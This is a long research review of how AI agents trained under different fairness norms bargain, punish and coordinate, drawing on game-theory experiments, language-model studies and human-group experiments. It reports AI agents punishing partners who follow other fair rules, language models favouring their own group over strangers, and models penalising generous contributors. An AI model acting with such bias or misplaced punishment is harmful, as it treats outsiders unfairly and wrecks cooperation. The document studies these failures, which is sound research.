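In the bargaining Coin Game, a partner can gain by following a different norm. An inequity-averse agent that takes a Disagreement coin gets a reward it wouldn't have got under the utilitarian policy. Its utilitarian partner records a debit and starts to punish, which it can do by waiting so that neither agent gets a coin. Stastny and colleagues found that agents classified some of their partners' actions as defection even though the partners were following an impartial welfare function.

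This may also explain why the roles mattered so much. If the advantaged agent is utilitarian, meaning it maximises the sum, it does not tolerate an inequity-averse partner taking the Disagreement coins that the partner treats as its fair share. If the advantaged agent is inequity-averse, it lets its partner take these coins, but a utilitarian partner never tries to, so there is nothing to punish.

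Cheating and sincere disagreement can produce the same action, and the debit measures only what the partner gained by it. Raising the threshold for punishment would help cheats as much as honest dissenters. To tell them apart, an agent has to ask whether some other fair rule would explain what its partner did.

### Agents that can change norms

A norm-adaptive policy can do this. Stastny and colleagues define it as a policy that selects a norm from a set on the basis of its history and acts compatibly with the one selected, with every norm in the set selected after some history. Their version of tit-for-tat takes a set of welfare functions instead of one:

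1. The agent picks a function from its set, at random or by preference, and acts on it.
2. If the partner seems to be following another welfare function, the agent draws again from its own set.
3. If the partner's behaviour looks like defection, the agent punishes as before.

Suppose both agents in Bach or Stravinsky accept both norms, redraw at random after each mismatch, and keep their choices once they match. Each draw has a one-half chance of matching, so they waste one round on average, or about 5 per cent of a 20-round game. They are equally likely to settle on Bach or Stravinsky, so their payoffs average 3 and 1.5 per round, leaving aside the wasted round. Random redrawing therefore gives roughly the same result as the shared coin, but doesn't require a coin that both agents can see.

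In the experiments, coordination in Bach or Stravinsky failed only when the agents' sets had no welfare function in common. An agent that only maximises the sum of payoffs and one that is only inequity-averse cannot converge, however long they search. Flexibility also produced large gains in the bargaining Coin Game. In the role assignment that had scored 0.12, the score rose to 0.69 when only the inequity-averse agent was made flexible, and to 0.91 when either the utilitarian agent alone or both agents were.

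The method requires the designer to list the welfare functions in advance and write the switching procedure by hand. With a long list, uniform redrawing could take many rounds. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving more weight to functions that partners are likely to use, which assumes the designer knows something about the partners.

### What flexibility costs

You can't tell who gained from a high normalised score, because either agreement can score 1. When a flexible agent meets a rigid one, the rigid agent never changes its norm, so the flexible agent keeps redrawing until it adopts that norm.

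The cost depends on how the partner was built. Suppose each developer chooses between a flexible agent and one that holds out for the outcome its own side prefers. Leaving out the rounds lost in searching, the payoffs to player 1 and player 2 are:

| | Player 2 holds out for Stravinsky | Player 2 is flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 holds out for Bach | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Player 1 is flexible | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

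Each player does better by being flexible against a rigid partner and rigid against a flexible one. Rigidity against a flexible partner raises player 1's payoff from 3 to 4 and player 2's from 1.5 to 2. This is a version of Chicken, the game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The conflict over composers has become a conflict over which developer builds the flexible agent. In the equilibrium where both developers choose at random, each builds a rigid agent one third of the time, so one pairing in nine ends in permanent failure.

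Stastny and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit on what two agents can get when each follows the norm that favours it. The limit applies when each norm is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing its policy alone. If player 2 follows the Stravinsky norm, player 1 does best by complying and getting 2, so it can't get more than 2 by following the Bach norm. Likewise, player 2 can get at most 1 if player 1 follows the Bach norm. Without some means of coordination, the pair may get much less.

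An agent can exceed this limit only by making itself exploitable. If player 2 conceded an average of 3 to anyone who insisted on Bach, then a player 1 that would have settled for 2 should insist as well. (Stastny and colleagues state the limit for every pairing. Their argument doesn't cover agents that each follow the norm favouring the partner, because a player 1 that gives up Stravinsky for Bach can then earn close to 4.)

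Developers could agree on a norm for handling disagreement. Stastny and colleagues call this a higher-order norm, meaning one whose normative policies are themselves norm-adaptive. An example is "if we disagree, draw at random between our norms, and punish anyone who refuses the draw". This protects a flexible agent from a partner that always insists on its own norm. But developers who never agreed on a welfare function may not have agreed on a higher-order norm either. One might favour a draw with equal odds, and another might weight the odds by how many agents follow each norm. A higher-order norm helps if developers find it easier to agree on the procedure than on the outcome.

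### Learning which norm pays

Agents might instead learn from experience when to insist. *The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) first explains why LOLA-type learners do badly in Chicken. Many of these algorithms approximate a strategy that is best if the partner observes it and adapts. A driver following that strategy goes straight, expecting the partner to swerve and the reward to be 1. If both drivers do this, they crash and each gets −100.

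Their remedy, Welfare Function Search, lets the learner choose among three objectives: its own reward, the smaller of the two rewards, and a small gap between them. Over many episodes, the learner tries different objectives and increasingly picks those that earn it the most reward. Against a simple learner that adapted to it, the agent ended up pursuing its own reward and did as well as LOLA's close variant had. When two Welfare Function Search agents were paired, they dropped their own reward as an objective, used a mixture of the other two, and avoided the crash.

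The choice of objectives on the menu matters, because a fair objective can still be wasteful. In the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky game, Levi and colleagues have both players minimise the gap between their payoffs, which leads them to randomise independently. With payoffs of 3 and 2, each player would then choose its preferred composer 60 per cent of the time and average 1.2, less than half the 2.5 they would average if one coin flip decided for both. The agents also need many episodes with the same partner, with both sides' strategies reset after each one, but agents that meet after deployment may have only one encounter.

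Researchers have applied Advantage Alignment, a successor to LOLA that requires less computation, to language models, though not yet to this problem. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to fine-tune models for a negotiation game. In each round the players exchange messages and then propose how to divide some coins, which are worth ten times as much to one player as to the other. Agents trained to maximise the joint reward earned 17.5 per round against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 against greedy agents, which earned 30.0, and averaged 41.6 when paired with copies of themselves.

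These agents resist exploitation better, but they have little to disagree about in this game. Each player values the coins more than the other does about half the time, so giving the coins to whoever values them more maximises the players' combined earnings and, over many rounds, also evens out their individual earnings. In a version where one player usually valued the coins more, the two norms would favour different ways of dividing the coins.

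### Conceding without rewarding unfair demands

If an agent accepts any deal that is better than no deal, its partners have a reason to make unfair demands. Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes that an agent make limited concessions, accepting a deal it considers unfair only if its partner also gets less than the partner would have got from the deal the agent considers fair.

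In Yudkowsky's example, both sides get 8 if they fail to agree. The first side thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first side 11. If the first side accepted that split, partners would profit from claiming a skewed idea of fairness. It can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second side, because the second side then gets less than the 12 it could have had. Both still get more than 8.

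A commenter on the post suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each side gets what the other considers fair for it. This gives payoffs of 11 and 12. Another commenter objected that a side's own payoff then no longer depends on what it concedes, so it loses nothing by being spiteful. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this problem by imposing a small loss for every step away from fairness, but it creates some waste. A later post, *Cooperative Oracles*, formalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited.

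In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, suppose player 1 considers payoffs of 4 for itself and 1 for player 2 fair, while player 2 considers 2 each fair. If each gets what the other considers fair for it, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1, which is also the limit Stastny and colleagues derived. The players could reach these payoffs with a shared lottery that gives equal chances to Bach, Stravinsky and a deliberate mismatch. They would waste a third of their rounds, but without a compromise they would waste all of them. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they would settle for slightly less than 2 and 1.

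### Improvements that need no agreement on fairness

Agents can accept a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on what is fair. A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. It is safe if this holds however the agents would otherwise have behaved, so they don't have to agree on what would have happened either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would go to war over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war.

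DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that are computer programs able to read each other's code. A renegotiating program works in this way:

1. It contains a default program, which may bargain as hard as its developer likes.
2. If its partner can also renegotiate, it works out what the two defaults would do together.
3. If the result is inefficient, both programs look up the outcome they would accept in its place.
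4. If these outcomes are the same, both programs carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults.

Suppose two assistants are scheduling a meeting for their employers. One slot is worth 3 to the first employer and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, a third is worth 1 to each, and failing to agree is worth 0 to both. By default, the assistants may insist on different slots and fail to agree, but they can be programmed to take the third slot when that happens. Because the third slot only replaces a failure, each employer keeps the chance that the other's assistant would have yielded by default.

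The programs still have to agree on the replacement, and that can restart the bargaining. DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program names a set of acceptable replacements, which may depend on the partner's program. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an efficient replacement from the overlap. Given some assumptions, each side is willing to include enough replacements to guarantee both players at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome. Accepting these replacements doesn't make a player worse off, because they give the partner no better deal than it could have got by renegotiating without them, except where the partner needs more to reach its own guaranteed minimum.

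In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, player 1's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 2 and player 2's is 1, so the guarantee is again 2 and 1. It can't go higher in general, since DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that agents with conflicting interests may rationally refuse to go beyond it. They also assume players are certain that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate. A partner trained to treat any offer to renegotiate as weakness would break this assumption.

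In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) have players play a token game, which is a symbolic copy of the original game. Before playing, they commit to real actions and payments for each symbolic result. The copy has the same strategic structure as the original because each player's payoffs are only scaled up or down and shifted by a constant. Agents should therefore play it as they would have played the original, but each result is at least as good for everyone as the matching result in the original.

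Their results imply that a token game can't help with asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky unless the players can make payments. Both agreements are already efficient, so the token game must leave their payoffs at (4, 1) and (2, 2). That fixes two payoffs for each player, which rules out stretching or shifting the player's payoffs, so a mismatch still gives both players 0.

With payments, player 1's payoffs can improve from 4, 2 and 0 to 4, 3 and 2, while player 2's stay the same. When the symbolic result is Stravinsky, the players actually choose Bach and player 1 transfers 1 to player 2, which leaves them with 3 and 2. A mismatch now gives player 1 a payoff of 2, but player 2 still gets 0. The arrangement is safe for both developers, but only player 1's developer gains.

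Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way for both players to benefit with the help of an outsider. Before playing, the players sell the outsider a contract. They also commit to choosing Bach in reality, whatever the symbolic result, because it has the highest total payoff. They then pay each other so that each ends up with the payoff from the symbolic result, and the contract holder gets whatever is left. In this game, the contract would pay 5 after a symbolic mismatch, 1 after Stravinsky and nothing after Bach. Anyone who thinks a mismatch is possible should be willing to pay something for the contract, and the players split the price. They must not learn the price until they have played, since it could affect what they expect of each other.

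Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes to see how often such improvements exist. Payments made improvements considerably more common and larger. They also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to adopt, since payments can move gains from one player to the other.

### When agents don't know each other's rewards

Nearly all of these methods assume each agent knows what its partner gains from every outcome. In Stastny and colleagues' experiments, the exact version of LOLA needs the partner's rewards during training. Tit-for-tat also needs them after deployment, to compute the debit and recognise which welfare function its partner is following. DiGiovanni and colleagues likewise assume that payoffs are known and that programs can read each other exactly.

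Companies that negotiate against each other have reasons to hide or misstate what they want. Suppose player 2 is egalitarian, must rely on player 1's report of its own payoffs, and can choose only Bach or Stravinsky. If player 1 truthfully reports that Stravinsky is worth 2 to it, player 2 chooses Stravinsky. If player 1 reports 0.5 instead, the smaller payoff appears to be 1 under Bach and 0.5 under Stravinsky, so player 2 chooses Bach and player 1 gets 4. The lie would change the outcome even if both agents followed the same welfare function.

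## How do learned habits of punishment fall on outsiders?

Agents can see whom others punish even when rewards are private. Vinitsky and colleagues built an agent, the Classifier Norm Model (CNM), that learns from the sanctions in its own population what counts as an offence. What it treats as an offence therefore depends on where it trained. The tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining experiments instead used a test written by their designer, which led them to mistake another norm for defection.

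### Learning what the group punishes

CNM agents move around a grid and can fire a short-range beam at one another. An agent with another in range has an opportunity to sanction it. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. Training then works like this:

1. After each opportunity, every agent in the population receives a record of who could have punished whom, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired.
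2. Each agent uses these records to train its own classifier, a neural network Ψ. Given an agent's current view *o*, the network returns a number between 0 and 1, which is high if the group tends to punish in such situations.
3. When an agent fires, the algorithm adds a term Ω to its reward. Ω is +α if Ψ(*o*) is at least 0.5, and −β if it is lower. An agent that doesn't fire gets no such term.
4. The agent learns by reinforcement to maximise its reward from the game plus Ω.

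The penalty for punishing against the group's pattern, β, was twice the reward for punishing in line with it, α. The weights α and β were 0.2 and 0.4 in one game and 1 and 2 in another. Agents learn to comply to avoid being hit by the beam, since the formula doesn't reward compliance. A first hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 and deducts 10 points.

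The classifier can exceed the 0.5 threshold even in situations where most agents go unpunished. Most opportunities pass without punishment, so the researchers trained the classifier on batches of 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished cases and gave the two sets equal weight. An accurate classifier therefore returns more than 0.5 for any situation that leads to punishment more often than average.

### One game, several norms

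In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group gains by planting only one colour. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Each agent gains more by eating than by planting. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey after eating, so the others can see what it has been doing. The second game poses the same problems with two kinds of pollution, and apples grow well only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up one kind.

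The comparison agents used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, A3C, without the added reward. Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times, and their plots show that CNM agents earned higher average returns in both. CNM agents fired about as often as the comparison agents in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so the gain came from a change in whom they hit.

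The researchers then altered the design in three ways, with ten runs of the pollution game for each:

- They normally stopped training the classifier after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When they let it continue, returns rose sharply and then collapsed. One possible reason is that agents stop doing what the group punishes, so the classifier gets no more examples of it and loses what it had learned.
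- When agents learned only from sanctions they had witnessed, they beat the comparison agents but fell short of agents with the full public record.
- Setting both weights to 0.9 lowered returns slightly.

Separate runs of the berry game settled on different colours, including blue, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those that plant nothing, their classifiers learn to label blue as approved. The added reward then encourages them to punish agents that don't plant blue, so planting blue becomes a norm.

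### Practice with a pointless rule

CNM agents have to learn how to punish as well as whom to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how agents learn to punish separately, by fixing the rules in advance, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022).

Their agents gather 24 kinds of berry, each worth 4 points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, further berries are worth only 1 point to that agent. Under the "important rule", an agent that eats the poisonous berry is marked by a change of colour that all the others can see but it can't. Under the "silly rule" condition, eating one particular harmless berry has the same effect. An agent that fires at an unmarked agent loses 20 points, and the target loses 35. If the target is marked, it still loses 35, but the shooter gains 15.

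Without any rule, populations never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal. With the important rule, they learned to avoid it, and their total returns were higher even with the losses from punishment. Adding the silly rule raised total returns further in the middle of training, during the fourth, fifth and sixth of ten equal stretches. With 15 populations of each type, the differences in the fourth and fifth stretches remained significant after correction for multiple tests (*t* = 3.94 and 3.26, with 28 degrees of freedom).

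Köster and colleagues attribute this to practice. When two berries are forbidden instead of one, more agents are marked, so there are more chances to practice punishing. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice on the pointless rule improves enforcement of the useful one. Once punishment is quick and reliable, agents learn more easily which berries to avoid.

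When populations had only the important rule, those that punished more in early training later spent less time poisoned (a correlation of −0.79). With both rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and not statistically significant. Since such correlations can have other causes, the researchers also tested trained agents one at a time in a room with only one object. Agents trained with the silly rule were quicker to hit a marked agent and slower to eat the poisonous berry.

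The extra rule also seems to have made punishment more accurate. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reported that some populations with only the important rule went back to firing at unmarked agents, while none with both rules did.

An agent that moves to another population can therefore still punish effectively wherever offenders carry the same mark, but it has to learn the local taboos from scratch. A newcomer that eats the harmless forbidden berry gains 4 points and loses 35 if caught, so eating it loses points on average once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11 per cent. The residents have mostly stopped eating the berry, so they have few offenders left to punish. A resident can earn 15 points each time it punishes the newcomer for eating one, almost as much as from eating four berries.

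### A visitor of the wrong colour

No published experiment appears to have mixed two populations of either kind, so what would happen to a visitor is an inference from the mechanism. An example with CNM's weights from the berry game shows how it could go wrong. Suppose nearly all the residents show blue and a visitor shows red, and that here colour has no effect on anyone's food. The residents' classifiers learned from the following (invented) records:

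| Colour of the agent in range | Opportunities | Punished | Rate | Classifier's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | 0.40 |
| Red | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 0.82 |

Red agents make up 40 per cent of the punished cases and 9 per cent of the unpunished ones, so if both groups are given equal weight, the probability that a case involving a red agent is a punished one is 0.40/(0.40 + 0.09), or about 0.82. The residents let red agents pass 88 per cent of the time in training. Even so, a resident now gains an extra 0.2 for shooting the red visitor and loses 0.4 for shooting a blue neighbour. With two quick hits, the residents would together gain 0.4, and the visitor would lose 10 points and up to 50 steps. The calculation does not include whether red agents do any harm.

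How often the residents would punish strangers depends on what else they could do. In the berry game, a berry is worth 1 or 2 points, so a resident with one in reach should usually eat it first. In the pollution game, α equals the value of an apple, so punishing a stranger would bring as much reward as eating one.

More contact wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. The classifier can't learn from the visitor's harmless behaviour once training has stopped. If training continued, each shot at the visitor would enter the public record as evidence that the group disapproves of red. The visitor may also have a classifier from a red population that rewards it for firing at blue residents, though it would be heavily outnumbered.

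### Language models and strangers

Language models can pick up such habits from the text they are given. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies, usually of eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Each agent then made one-off decisions about whether to share or keep ten points.

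Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to its own group's candidate minus those it gave to the other. Among the models that responded to group names, the name alone typically produced about 2 points of favouritism. The history of play added between 3.5 and 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers who merely carried the group's name. To find out what the agents had taken from the history, Chen replaced it with scripted ones:

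| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

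Most models copied whatever their group had done. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies when the societies formed naturally, but it took sides after reading a partisan history. A developer who tests such a model only among even-handed partners would therefore miss how it behaves in a partisan group. The results in the last column are better for visitors, because the stronger models gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group. The four smallest OpenAI models gave more weight to the group.

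The size of these effects depends on the prompt's wording. GPT-4.1 mini showed no effect of history with a plain-prose prompt, but the nine strongest OpenAI models showed the effect under all four wordings Chen tried.

Chen's tests with cheats come closer to punishment than giving a stranger less does, since the stranger hasn't done anything wrong. Several models, including o3 and the smaller ones, gave a cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheat from the other group. Agents could also give up a point to publicly disavow a cheat in their own group, and on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models, nearly all agents did. When the rest of the group excused the cheat, a protection a lone visitor would lack, the share fell to 44 per cent for GPT-4.1, 42 per cent for GPT-4o and 8 per cent for o3.

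Formally joining a group doesn't help a newcomer much at first. Agents running on 11 of the 15 models gave about 9 points to an established member and about 1 to a newcomer that had just switched groups. They didn't punish members that had left.

Some language models punish in ways that enforce no sensible norm. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) studies a public goods game, in which players pay into a shared pot and can then pay to penalise one another. In the study, models often penalised the most conspicuous contributor. They did so from the first round, before they had any history to react to, and the punishment they received in one round was almost unrelated to the punishment they gave in the next. A model with 32 billion parameters penalised low contributors instead. Among models that penalise conspicuous contributors, a generous visitor could be punished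 for its generosity, and would be wrong to conclude that the group has a rule against it.

### Learning local custom from the record

The public record that trains the residents could also train the visitor. Vinitsky and colleagues imagine a shared database of honks, each stored with dashcam footage, from which cars could learn how driving customs differ between cities. The cars' developers wouldn't have to reveal any rewards or policies. In the example above, a visitor could train a new classifier on the residents' 10,000 records and learn that red is risky before anyone fired at it.

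Leibo and colleagues argue that one of the main things sanctions do is teach onlookers what is expected. When somebody complains to a friend about the prime minister's conduct, the prime minister doesn't hear it, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. An agent visiting from another population could learn local norms this way, but it would need a reason to use what it learns. Wynn and colleagues supply one by having a community of language models withhold its solutions from a newcomer that breaks a local rule.

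A record of sanctions is least informative about the rules that everyone obeys. In Köster and colleagues' populations, punishment rose and then fell as agents learned to avoid the forbidden berries. A visitor that arrived late would see few punishments and might conclude that nothing was forbidden. To learn the rule, it would need old records, or it could watch what the residents avoid. Li and colleagues note that compliant behaviour also narrows down the possible rules. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* learned rules without any sanctions.

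The record can also mislead, because CNM agents sometimes fire at rivals to get at their berries, and the database stores those shots as disapproval. Outside a simulation, a visitor also has trouble telling whether an act is a sanction. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* points out that what counts as a sanction varies between cultures. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* notes that human societies also differ in who is expected to punish and how, so the visitor may have to learn those rules too.

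Even a visitor that reads the record correctly has to change both what it plants and what it punishes. If it starts planting blue like everyone else but keeps its old classifier, it will still earn 0.2 each time it punishes a resident for being blue.

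## What happened when human groups with different norms were put together?

Experimenters have put members of different groups together, compared how groups punish, and studied how people punish when they disagree about what is fair. These results need some adjustment before they apply to AI agents, because people can talk to each other, get angry, and keep learning during the experiment.

### Merging two vocabularies

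Weber and Camerer (2003), in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, ran the equivalent of a cross-play test on students. The students worked in pairs, and both members of a pair had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, one student, the "manager", described eight of the photographs, and the other, the "employee", had to pick them out in the right order. The faster they finished, the more both earned. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one.

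One pair began by describing the two men and a woman in a photograph, their clothes, and the charts on their computers. A few rounds later, they called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

The researchers then merged two pairs into a group with one manager and two employees, one from each pair, and had the group play ten more rounds. They did this 11 times.

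| Stage | Average completion time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| First round | 249 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First round after the merger | 130 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Last five rounds after the merger | 61 |

All 11 groups slowed down after the merger. Group size doesn't explain this, since five groups that had three members from the start were as fast as the pairs. The manager's old partner slowed down too, presumably because both the partner and the newcomer had to listen to the longer descriptions. In the first merged round, the old partner took 114 seconds and the newcomer took 146.

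Before the merger, the participants saw the complete records of both pairs and guessed the average time for the ten merged rounds. The one person left out of the merged group could win $10 for a close guess. The average guess was 69 seconds, 17 more than the recent average of 52. The actual average was 86 seconds, an increase of 34. A developer who uses two systems' separate self-play scores to predict how well they will work together could make the same mistake.

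The participants also blamed each other. Employees who changed managers had rated their old manager's competence at 6.7 out of 9, but rated the new manager's at 4.8. Employees who stayed with their manager rated the newcomer as less competent than the manager, even though they recognised that the newcomer had the harder job. One newcomer, whose old pair had called a photograph "cupboard in back", asked whether it had a cupboard. The manager replied, "I don't know, just look for the coffee mugs!"

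The slowdown should also occur in trained agents, because it requires only arbitrary codes that formed separately, as in Hanabi. The recovery may not, because the manager could fall back on ordinary English and the newcomer could ask questions, while a reinforcement learner with a fixed policy can do neither. Language-model agents are better placed to recover, since they share a language and can remember what a partner meant. Agents can also misplace blame without the annoyance that humans feel, as the tit-for-tat agents did in the bargaining experiments.

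### Protecting one's own

An experiment with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, let an onlooker fine another player, which Weber and Camerer's experiment didn't allow. Player A received ten kina, the local currency, and chose how much to give to player B. Player C, the onlooker, had five kina and could spend one or two of them to punish A, who lost three for each one spent. C decided in advance how to respond to each of the 11 possible gifts. The players knew one another's clans but not their identities.

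The experimenters varied which players came from the same clan so that they could separate two possible biases, harshness towards offenders from other clans and concern for victims from the onlooker's own clan. Only the second was clear, as onlookers protected victims from their own clan much more than other victims, whichever clan the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency from onlookers of their own clan, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the onlooker was from their clan.

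So the main danger for a visitor may be that nobody steps in when a resident treats it badly. But the experiment varied group membership and didn't depend on the clans having different ideas of a fair gift, so it is evidence about partiality more than about clashing norms. Real clans also have kinship and shared history. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2012) note that most economists instead assign people at random to groups such as "red" and "blue", which have no connection with relationships outside the laboratory. Later experiments on bias against outsiders have had mixed results, and in some, onlookers did punish outsiders more harshly than they did people with no group.

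A reinforcement learner does not favor its own group unless its reward or its training partners lead it to. Language models may pick up a similar bias from text, as Chen's results with arbitrary group names suggest.

### Punishing generosity

Groups can also disagree about which behaviour deserves punishment. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) had 1,120 students in 16 cities play the same public goods game. In groups of four, each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player. If everyone contributed everything, each player earned 32 tokens instead of 20, but any single player earned more by keeping their tokens.

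Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then spend tokens to punish them. Each token spent took three from the target. Players never learned who had punished them.

In every city some players punished people who had contributed as much as they had, or more. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in some cities, while in others players punished generous members as harshly as free riders. The cities differed much less in how they punished free riders. These are the three cities with the highest contributions under punishment and the three with the lowest:

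| City | Mean contribution without punishment (of 20) | Mean contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish did not significantly change contributions.

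Revenge explains part of this. Players who had just been punished spent more on punishing people who contributed at least as much as they did, and the effect was highly significant in seven cities when each was analysed separately. Punishment was anonymous, so players had to guess who had punished them, and high contributors were the most likely to have done it. Herrmann and colleagues also list suspicion of people who seem too generous, a taste for dominance, and a wish for everyone to behave alike as other possible motives. Antisocial punishment was harsher where the public was more tolerant of tax evasion and fare-dodging and where the rule of law was weaker, though these are correlations across only 16 groups of students.

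Players in each city played only with others from the same city, so we can only guess what would happen if they were mixed. A player used to Boston's norms would probably take a fine as a demand to contribute more. In a group that fines its most generous members, contributing more could bring another fine. AI agents trained in different populations could misread each other in the same way.

Reinforcement learners probably won't punish out of revenge as humans do, since they punish only if doing so increases their reward. The same behaviour can still arise in another way, as it did in the language models that penalised the most conspicuous contributor.

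### Feuds between two fair rules

In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012) created a disagreement about fairness within a single group. They also used a public goods game, but some members benefited more from the common project than others. Players who were punished could punish back.

Unequal benefits cause trouble because they can make two reasonable rules conflict. In an invented example, each of four players has 20 tokens, and every token contributed to the project pays 0.5 tokens to each of two players and 0.375 to each of the other two. If everyone contributes 20, the first two earn 40 each and the others earn 30 each. If the second two contribute only 12 each, all four earn 32. A player who contributes 12 follows the rule "everyone ends up with the same" but falls 8 tokens short under the rule "everyone contributes the same".

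If a player who believes in equal contributions fines one who doesn't, the fine looks to the target like an unprovoked attack, and the target may fine back. In Herrmann and colleagues' game, when two players each spend one token to fine the other, each loses 4 tokens, including the one spent. Three such exchanges use up the 12 tokens that each gained from the project.

In *Normative conflict and feuds*, Nikiforakis and colleagues found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud in groups with competing norms than in groups without them. The possibility of a feud kept people contributing, but the cost of feuding cancelled out the group's gains from the extra cooperation. An evaluation that counts only contributions would therefore rate such a group as a success.

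Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012) use a game-theoretic model and an experiment in *How Norms Can Generate Conflict* to argue that deals can fail even when everyone involved has cooperative motives. This can happen, for example, when people share a general obligation but expect each other to meet it in different ways.

Anger surely helps to keep human feuds going, but a feud between AI agents needs only two agents that each classify the other's sanctions as offences and respond to offences with sanctions. Stastny and colleagues' definition of a norm allows this, because its test for deviations is applied to a history of actions and may not distinguish a punishment from an offence. Whether the feud lasts would depend on how long each agent keeps punishing. Human feuds can also end because people worry about their reputation with onlookers or tire of the quarrel, and designers would have to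 build some equivalent into AI agents.

### Badges that show who follows which norm

People could avoid many of these losses if they knew in advance which norm a stranger follows. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show how visible but arbitrary traits, such as dress or dialect, could come to indicate which norm a person follows.

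In the model, each person has one of two behaviours and one of two markers. Strangers can see the marker but not the behaviour. People interact in pairs within their own group, and each gets 1 + δ, where δ is positive, if their behaviours match, or 1 if they differ. Partners meet at random when the parameter *e* is 1 and always share a marker when it is 0.

Markers acquire meaning through four processes:

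1. People imitate those who do well. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the shares of a group with each behaviour, *p*₁ changes by δ*p*₁*p*₀(*p*₁ − *p*₀)[1 − (1 − *e*)*R*²] per step, where *R* is the correlation between behaviour and marker. Whichever behaviour is more common therefore spreads, so neighbouring groups can settle on different ones.
2. Migration ties markers to behaviour. Suppose 90 per cent of one group has behaviour 1 and 90 per cent has marker 1, with no link between the two, while in a second group both figures are 10 per cent. If the groups mix completely, 82 per cent of people have either both 1s or both 0s, and a marker has become a good clue to behaviour.
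3. The marker that goes with the local majority's behaviour spreads, because people who display it match their partners more often and attract imitators. This strengthens the link further.
4. Some people copy their behaviour from one person and their marker from another, which weakens the link at a rate *r*.

The full equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so McElreath and colleagues simulated them. Groups became marked when migration was weak enough for their behaviours to stay different, *r* was small, and people met partners with their own marker often enough (a low *e*). Once *R* reaches 1, the bracket in the first step shrinks to *e*, so with *e* at 0.3, the disadvantage of being in the minority is less than a third of what it would be without markers.

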